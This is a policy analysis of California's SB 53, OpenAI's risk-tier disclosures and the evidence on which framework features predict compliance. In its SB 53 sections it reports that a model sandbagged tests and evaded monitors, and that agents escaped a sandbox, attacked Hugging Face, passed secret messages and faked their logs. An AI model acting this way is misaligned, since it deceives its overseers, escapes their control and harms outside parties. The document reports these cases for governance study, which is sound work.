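In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published tiers for judging its models, but its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra neither assigned nor mentioned them. The Midas Project objected most to the missing assessment of loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

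OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed these models, remained the foundation, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explained how the company's practices align with particular legal requirements.

The table compares the law, the framework and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for each of the four kinds of risk in the Frontier Governance Framework.

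| Risk | Does SB 53 count it as catastrophic? | Tiers in OpenAI's legal framework | Astra system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Yes, if the model attacks without meaningful human oversight | Three | Critical under the Preparedness Framework, no tier |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon | Three | No tier |
| Loss of control | Yes, if the model evades its developer or user | Three, mostly labeled exploratory | Tests of alignment and monitoring, no tier |
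| Harmful manipulation | No | None yet | No tier |

The complaint is weakest for manipulation, because OpenAI had no tiers to assign and SB 53 doesn't cover that risk. Readers lose little from the missing label in cyber offense, since a model that meets the Critical definition would also meet Tier 3.

For loss of control, by contrast, readers can't tell whether OpenAI would put Astra in Tier 1 or Tier 2. OpenAI puts a model in Tier 2 if it can match an expert on complex, sustained tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model could stay undetected while deliberately underperforming on tests, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to attempt sabotage. It also reports that Astra violated restrictions less often than its predecessor.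 These results are directly relevant but don't settle the question, and neither does the Preparedness Framework, because its nearest category, AI self-improvement, covers only part of the danger.

Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on its exact wording. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model. It could argue that tiers it calls exploratory were not yet practicable. But it also wrote, without that qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

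If OpenAI carried out that review for Astra, SB 53 required it to summarize the review and its result. If it skipped the review, it departed from its framework. OpenAI's best defense is that the card's alignment tests are the summary, since the statute doesn't mention tiers and accepts a system card. That would make the loss-of-control charge a dispute over how much a "summary" has to contain. The defense is plausible, but it's hard to call test scores the result of an assessment meant to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

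Forlini writes in Fortune that each tier brings its own mitigations, but OpenAI's tables contain only descriptions and examples. Publishing a tier would have shown readers how dangerous OpenAI thought Astra was, without obliging the company to take any particular step. OpenAI's log of changes to the card lists no added tiers through September 29, two weeks after the complaint became public.

### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

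SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
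4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category of reportable incidents could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the incident against each element of that category. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but might instead have used every available means to finish the task. The category excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but this evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. The hardest element to meet was increased catastrophic risk, because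 stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties. New York and Illinois define incidents identically, so their laws probably would not have covered it either.

On August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research published findings that strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive. Agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. But the definition requires every element, and the question of catastrophic risk remained open.

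This gap was deliberate. According to the Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The law therefore mostly excludes near misses, which would let a regulator learn from failures that caused no harm. Even a reportable incident would have given the state little information, because the form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

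State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim about the break-in and had an interest in being proved right. But OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also came to think the law too weak, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

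SB 53's reporting rule didn't cover the break-in, but its requirement that developers follow their published frameworks still could. OpenAI promises in its legal framework to run models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so OpenAI may have kept that promise even though the break-in happened.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

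California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and announced a subpoena at the start of October. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, quotes Bonta as saying he aims to determine whether the company failed in a responsibility to prevent its models from committing or enabling cyberattacks. Neither Bonta's statement nor Duball's report ties the subpoena to SB 53, so the state may be relying on other laws.

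No finding or fine appears to have been issued under SB 53 by early December. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still described California as making the first choices about implementation, such as how detailed frameworks should be.

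An attorney general can't find most breaches without help from insiders. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or over the problem. That list doesn't include outside evaluators. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

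The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, had found the office's supervision very cooperative until then. Companies that receive a request must explain themselves to a regulator that can punish them, though the request isn't an accusation.

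### Duties, or smaller promises?

If a state fined Larkfield, the invented company, for every breach of its testing policy, Larkfield could avoid the fines by replacing its 2% limit with a vague promise. Model Republic argues that frontier developers are responding to the law in this way, and predicts that a system in which companies write their own rules will end up with the weakest ones. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes a justification.

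The two-document pattern partly supports this view. Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy two months after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change seven months before the law passed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still has its rule on halting development. The law may have encouraged both companies to keep their strictest promises in documents it can't enforce, but there is little sign that it made them abandon those promises.

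The legal framework that OpenAI wrote to satisfy California and the EU has categories for loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework lacks. Legal pressure therefore widened the range of risks that OpenAI promises to address. The dispute over Astra is about whether the company then did the additional work.

Model Republic's argument is harder to assess because of the size of the fine. If $1 million is too little to deter a breach, as Model Republic says, it also seems too little to make a company weaken its framework. Both claims can be true if companies fear the fine less than an official finding that they broke their own safety rules, which could damage their reputation or help people who sue them. That is likely for companies selling shares or seeking government contracts, but nobody has yet seen the effects of such a finding.

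The law does, however, allow enforcement when a breach is clear. When xAI released a model in 2025 that exceeded its published limit on dishonesty, no public body could act. If a large developer released a model in 2026 that exceeded a limit in the framework it had published for SB 53, the attorney general could sue.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, defends the decision not to prescribe standards. According to Model Republic, he thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point when technology moves faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues add that disclosure can produce the evidence for better rules later.

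SB 53's history gives Ball some support. Within seven months of taking effect, its most detailed safety provision, the definition of a reportable incident, failed to cover the first major case. But lawmakers can delegate the details without handing them to the companies. Arnold and Llerena want to give agencies the power to revise incident rules as experience accumulates. Model Republic points to financial accounting, where an expert private board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. It also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such body exists for frontier AI.

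Ball's argument is strong against writing capability thresholds into a statute, since even the companies call some of their own tiers exploratory. It is much weaker against procedural rules, because California could require every developer to publish the tier it assigned to each model, and the reasons, without deciding what the tiers should be.

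## Which features of a framework predict that it will be used

A legislature that wants companies to follow AI frameworks has to choose among measures such as precise limits, public reports, outside audits and fines. A company writing a policy for its own engineers makes smaller choices about length, wording and whom to consult. Researchers have rarely tested which of these choices work for AI, so the strongest evidence comes from older industries, mainly chemical plants and other factories.

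A feature predicts use if organizations follow frameworks that have it more than frameworks that lack it, other things being equal. Suppose the testing policy at Larkfield, the invented company, names the engineer who must run each test, while a rival's policy names nobody, and Larkfield runs its tests more often. Naming the engineer may have helped, but Larkfield may also have more staff, or a founder who has seen a patient come to harm. A company like that would probably both write clearer rules and follow them. To tell whether the wording made a difference, a researcher would have to compare companies that are alike in these respects, or assign the wording at random.

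For AI, almost nobody has done either, and Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments in their review. Researchers have also measured different outcomes. Some asked how easy people found a guideline, while others checked whether factories obeyed the law or how much they polluted. A feature can improve one of these outcomes without changing the others.

### Guidelines tested with the people who would use them

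Future users who help write a framework can point out terms they don't understand and steps that don't fit their jobs before publication. They may also feel more committed to the result. Two related studies tested guidance that researchers developed this way.

In *RAI Guidelines*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) drew 22 guidelines on responsible AI from research papers and revised them with AI developers and experts on technical standards. They put the guidelines into a web tool, using advice from ten practitioners at a large technology company, and tested it on 14 others there. Each spent up to 20 minutes thinking about their own projects with the tool and up to 20 minutes doing so with Microsoft's fairness checklist. The tool averaged 66 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and the checklist averaged 44.

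The 22-point gap is probably not due to chance, even with 14 participants, but its cause is unclear. Madaio and colleagues had also written Microsoft's checklist with practitioners, so users had helped with both texts. Participants saw the checklist as an ordinary web page, whereas the tool showed them the guidelines one at a time on illustrated cards, with examples and a summary at the end. The checklist might have scored much better on cards. Participants also thought the checklist was more suitable for audits and certification, so ease of use may not be a good guide to which text best holds people to account.

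In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts through five versions of a form in which a team describes an AI system, the people it could affect, its risks and the planned remedies. They then filled in the form for an app that helps people in meetings, and asked 8 practitioners and 5 experts to compare the result with a generic report containing nearly the same information. The evaluators rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, but rated both reports as easy to navigate and suitable for people in different roles.

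The paper describes the evaluators as new participants. But the eight practitioners have the same sex, job and years of experience as the first eight people who helped design the form, and their ages differ by at most a year. Two of the five experts match earlier experts in sex, age and experience. This could be a clerical error, but if the same people took part twice, they were partly evaluating their own work.

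The two studies are reasonable evidence that working with users can produce clear and fairly complete guidance, but very little evidence that people will follow it. Neither team checked months later whether anyone still used the guidance.

### Role, workflow and effort

People are more likely to act on a rule if they know it is addressed to them. Kuehnert and colleagues found that, for many responsible-AI tools, it is unclear who in an organization should use them and when. Constantinides and colleagues tried to solve this by showing users only the guidelines for their role and stage of work, and 10 of their 14 participants found the guidelines comprehensive and suited to their roles. But an engineer in the development stage still had to go through 20 of the 22 guidelines, so the study provides little evidence of how much a closer fit would help.

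A framework can also leave out people whose help it needs. In the American Arbitration Association's survey of 500 leaders, 80% said that their IT staff contribute to decisions on AI governance, but only 35% said the same of legal and compliance staff. Asked what most separates effective from ineffective governance, 68% chose strong collaboration among legal, technical and business teams. That is an opinion, and it is more about organizations than about the text of frameworks. A framework can require a lawyer's signature, but the requirement will probably be more useful at a company whose lawyers and engineers already work well together.

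Fit with existing workflow has more support as a predictor of use. Teams need less persuading to run a check at a point where they already stop to review their work. One compliance expert liked Bogucka and colleagues' form because it followed the usual stages of product development, and argued that filling it in should be part of what teams "are already used to doing". Evidence on fairness checklists and security guidance also supports this.

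The American Arbitration Association's data fit this explanation. Among the organizations surveyed, 72% apply governance during development and testing, 37% when a system is ready to launch, and 4% when they retire it. Most software teams have a testing routine, and few have one for shutting a system down. But leaders may also put checks in development because they think mistakes there are the most harmful, whatever the routine.

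Frameworks that take less effort to use should also be used more, since people who are short of time skip long documents. One of the ten practitioners who advised Constantinides and colleagues said that "the sheer number of the guidelines is the main difficulty". Six of Bogucka and colleagues' evaluators wanted software to help fill in the report. Such software would almost certainly lead to more finished reports, but it could also let a team approve a plausible list of risks without thinking about any of them. Low effort therefore predicts whether people complete the forms better than it predicts whether they do the work carefully.

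### A code without sanctions

The best-known test of an industry code concerns Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's main trade association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen badly, partly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices.

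The association had few ways to make members follow the framework. One of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. The association did not require outside checks of these reports, and it had not expelled any member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) sets out two opposing predictions. The code might work by embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers, creating new norms, and spreading advice on cutting pollution. Or it might attract polluters who wanted a respectable label (adverse selection) and let members adopt it on paper while doing little (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, in which a company benefits from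 the industry's better reputation while others do the work.

King and Lenox used the US government's records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product. This let them compare how much members and non-members improved from year to year.

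Members polluted more than similar companies when the program began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In two of the analyses they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within the same company, they found no significant difference after companies joined or left, so they were cautious about claiming that the program did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than non-members.

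The result has other limits. King and Lenox measured toxic emissions, so members may have improved more in other areas, such as worker safety or emergency planning. If members reported their early emissions more fully than other companies did, they would have looked dirtier at the start, relative to those companies, than they were. Emissions are also an outcome, so the study can't show whether companies ignored the code or followed it with little effect on pollution.

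King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body that Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The Institute could turn to a government regulator, and twice shared its assessment of a member with the regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that industry codes may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate members and impose penalties.

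By 2002, Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programs rely on outside pressure and impartial checks, and give members a forum for changing the rules.

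### Outside verification

Outside audits should make organizations more likely to follow a framework, because managers expect auditors to find gaps and because auditors may find problems that managers didn't know about. The strongest evidence comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management published in 1996. It requires a facility to review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. A company may itself declare that it meets the standard, but the standards body strongly encourages outside audits and certification.

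In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities spent less time in violation of the rules than they would have without certification. Well-run facilities may be more likely to seek a certificate, so the researchers accounted for each facility's compliance history and corrected statistically for the choice to join. Their *Covenants with weak swords* found that, in a sample of over 3,000 facilities, certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

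These studies are much better than anything comparable on AI, but they don't isolate the effect of the audit. A certified facility has a management system, an outside auditor and a certificate to show customers, and any of them could explain the result. Potoski and Prakash suspect that audits deter deliberate violations and that the management system prevents violations caused by ignorance, but they had no direct evidence for this.

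Cost may also matter. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, which would discourage companies that wanted only a label. Responsible Care's only such filter was membership of the association. An expensive framework may have fewer adopters who take it more seriously, which complicates the case for frameworks that require little effort.

Other researchers are less convinced that environmental management systems help. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* lists studies on both sides and notes that the vast majority of facilities with all or part of such a system have no third-party certification. Studies that compare "adopters" with other facilities may therefore mix audited systems with unaudited ones, which could explain some of the disagreement.

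### Inspectors and penalties

A penalty gives a company a reason to follow an expensive rule only if someone is likely to notice a breach. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

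The two findings are consistent if companies that volunteer are more sincere than those that promise in order to escape a penalty, and if close inspection makes both keep their promises. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

There is little evidence on how penalties work for AI, and neither New York City's law nor California's shows what a serious one would do. New York City's fines for missing bias audits are small, and the city rarely looked for violations. California's law is too new to have led to a known fine. The factory studies suggest that a regulator with more inspectors would achieve more than one with a larger maximum fine and nobody to investigate.

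### Public reports and customers

Public reporting works by letting outsiders notice poor performance, so companies act in advance to avoid embarrassment. King and Lenox warn that when outsiders can't see performance, a shared code can become a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike, so poor performers benefit from the reputation that good ones earned.

The emissions records that King and Lenox used are a large example of public reporting. The government began collecting them in 1987, and by 1996 the industry's emissions, weighted for toxicity, had fallen by nearly half. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. The fall suggests that reporting may have helped, but nearly the whole industry had to report, so there was no similar group of non-reporting companies for comparison. The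 evidence would be stronger if some states had started reporting years before others.

For AI, a public report mostly lets outsiders check more, as it did with xAI's limit on dishonesty. Scores based on public documents, like those of Wang and colleagues, can't show whether reporting also improves conduct.

Customers can make a framework worth adopting by refusing to buy from companies without it. Ford has required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates, and some British clients ask for Cyber Essentials. Such demands probably explain many adoptions, but a supplier may not follow the framework once it has the certificate, since most customers never visit to check.

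Ordinary consumers seem to have less influence than large buyers. Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three certified factories, and only one thought the certificate sent a signal to consumers, but all nine environmental regulators they spoke to saw it as a sign of some commitment. An AI buyer with technical staff could play a role like Ford's, but a patient whose hospital uses Larkfield's program has no practical way to do so.

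### Precise wording and the power to decide what a rule covers

Precise wording should help because employees know what to do and outsiders can see when they haven't done it. Responsible Care's pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

There is little evidence that precision alone makes companies follow a rule. xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty, then released a model that exceeded it. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, doesn't limit how much factories pollute, yet certified factories obeyed the law more. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the standard strictly requires companies to do what they say they will do but doesn't require excellent results. The comparison with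 Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, is rough because the two programs attracted different companies, but it suggests that a company's own procedures can be effective when someone checks them. Precision is probably most useful when combined with such checks.

Who decides whether a rule applies may matter more than how the rule is worded. The easiest way for a company to avoid a burdensome duty is to conclude that it isn't covered. New York's hiring law lets employers decide whether they are covered, and few have posted audits. OpenAI and Google made similar decisions about their own frameworks.

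The emissions records show that a fixed reporting threshold can achieve wide coverage. A US factory with at least ten full-time employees had to report if it made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds. According to King and Lenox, the database covered more than 95% of the chemical industry's production. To know whether New York's rule applies, an employer must instead judge how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

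The two laws aren't directly comparable, because they had different enforcers and a factory could misreport its chemicals. But an inspector can weigh a chemical or check purchase records, whereas proving how a recruiter reached a decision is much harder. A fixed trigger only determines who is covered. The Responsible Care code clearly covered every member of the chemical association, but it had no visible effect on their pollution.

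### What carries over to AI

Of these programs, ISO 14001 is the closest parallel to ISO/IEC 42001. Both are international standards for management systems, allow outside audits, and don't require a particular result. The factory studies give some reason to expect that certified companies will be better at obeying laws on AI. They give less reason to expect better conduct where no law applies, because Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with government rules that inspectors enforced. An auditor of an AI company often has only the company's own objectives to check.

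Voluntary pledges by frontier developers look more like the early version of Responsible Care. The companies judge their own progress, and a signatory that falls short stays on the list. The companies' motives may also be similar. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of trade associations, observed that such codes emerge in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. A company in that position wants a better reputation, and it can sometimes get one without improving its conduct.

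There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so each can watch the others more easily. But they also compete hard. Rees attributed part of the nuclear institute's success to regulation that limited competition among power companies, and AI companies have no such protection. A developer that shares its best safety methods might help a rival launch sooner.

Measurement is the hardest thing to carry over from the chemical industry to AI. Chemical companies reported pounds of named substances under a common legal definition, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers report scores on tests they often choose themselves, and one company's refusal rate may not be comparable to another's. A researcher could therefore count how many developers publish such scores without learning whose models are safer.

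Short and Toffel's finding about companies with poor compliance records probably applies to AI too, because it doesn't depend on the kind of harm. A voluntary framework is likely to have the least effect at the companies with the worst records, so its average effect will be larger than its effect there.

### Why the Frontier Model Forum's high scores prove little

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% on the 2023 White House pledges, far above the other signatories. Membership could plausibly help companies keep their promises, since Wang and colleagues note that the Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments, but the difference in scores doesn't establish that it does.

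But the Forum's six members are also the signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They already had staff who test models and write system cards, and both activities count toward fulfilling the pledge. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Company size alone doesn't explain the scores, because IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce are large but scored only 50% to 53%. The scores may instead depend on whether a company is a leading developer.

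The members may also have helped to shape the promises. All six were among the first seven signatories, and the White House needed their consent. The first version of the pledge defined its scope by naming existing models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. This doesn't establish who wrote which terms, and Wang and colleagues don't examine the drafting. But companies rarely volunteer for terms they can't meet, so the promises may have described what the leading developers were already doing or about to do.

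Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored much lower than the members. This suggests that signing early was not enough, but one company is not conclusive evidence, and Inflection also differed from the others in size. There were only 16 companies, and the same six were Forum members, signed early and had leading models, so no statistical adjustment could reliably separate these three factors.

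### Two studies that could separate the causes

A better study would use archived web pages to score all 16 companies on the same 30 indicators as of June 2023, a month before the first companies signed the pledge, and again every six months. If the six leading developers already scored about 70% in June 2023, the pledge mostly described what they were already doing. If their scores rose sharply after July while those of similar companies that hadn't signed did not, the pledge probably helped.

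Amazon and Meta signed the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023 but joined the Frontier Model Forum only in May 2024, so their scores could help show whether membership has an effect. A jump soon after they joined, with no similar jump at other companies, would suggest that it does. Two companies are too few for a firm answer, and they might have joined because they were already planning to do more. The scores also depend on what each company published.

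To learn which features work, researchers need many organizations and some control over what each receives. Suppose an association of hospitals buys software from 160 companies like Larkfield and can set conditions in their contracts. It could assign them at random to four equal groups:

| | No visits during the year | An inspector visits twice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy says "test updates appropriately" | 40 companies | 40 companies |
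| Policy sets 1,000 messages and a 2% limit | 40 companies | 40 companies |

All 160 companies would have to keep automatic logs of their tests. At the end of the year, the association would collect the logs without warning and count the companies that had tested every update on at least 1,000 recent messages. It would apply this measure to every group, because a company could comply with the vague policy by doing almost nothing. Hospitals would also record how many urgent messages each program missed, to show whether more testing helped patients.

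Random assignment would spread larger or more careful companies roughly evenly among the groups. The association could then compare 80 companies under each wording, and 80 with inspections against 80 without. It could also test whether precise wording works only when an inspector visits. If 30% of companies normally test every update, the association would probably detect a feature that raised this to 50%, but chance variation would usually hide a rise to 35%. Finding no effect would therefore rule out only large effects.

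An experiment like this is possible for hospital suppliers and product teams but hardly for frontier developers, since there are only about a dozen. New state laws don't create a natural comparison group either, because they all cover the same few companies.

### Strength of the evidence

Confidence in the table refers to whether the feature makes organizations follow an AI framework more, other things being equal.

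| Feature | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Potoski and Prakash: certified factories obeyed pollution law more; other studies disagree, and none isolates the audit | Moderate |
| Penalties | Short and Toffel: facilities under close surveillance kept their promises more; King and Lenox: a code without sanctions brought no faster improvement | Moderate when inspectors are active, low for fines alone |
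| Who decides whether the rule applies | Few employers posted audits under New York's law, where they judge their own coverage; a fixed trigger covered most chemical production | Low to moderate |
| Fit to existing workflow | Interviews at many companies agree; no experiment | Low to moderate |
| Customer demand | Large buyers such as Ford require certificates | Moderate for adoption, low for faithful use |
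| Public reporting | Emissions fell by nearly half while factories had to report them, with no comparison group | Low to moderate |
| Precise wording | Makes breaches visible; xAI broke a precise limit, and ISO 14001 worked without output targets | Low by itself, higher together with a check |
| Fit to the addressee's role | Constantinides and colleagues: 10 of 14 users found the guidelines suited to their roles; Bogucka and colleagues found no clear gain over a generic report | Low |
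| Design together with users | The same two studies, with 14 and 13 evaluators; neither measured later use | Low |
| Low effort | Users ask for shorter texts and automatic filling; costly ISO 14001 certificates may screen out insincere adopters | Low, and it may reduce care |
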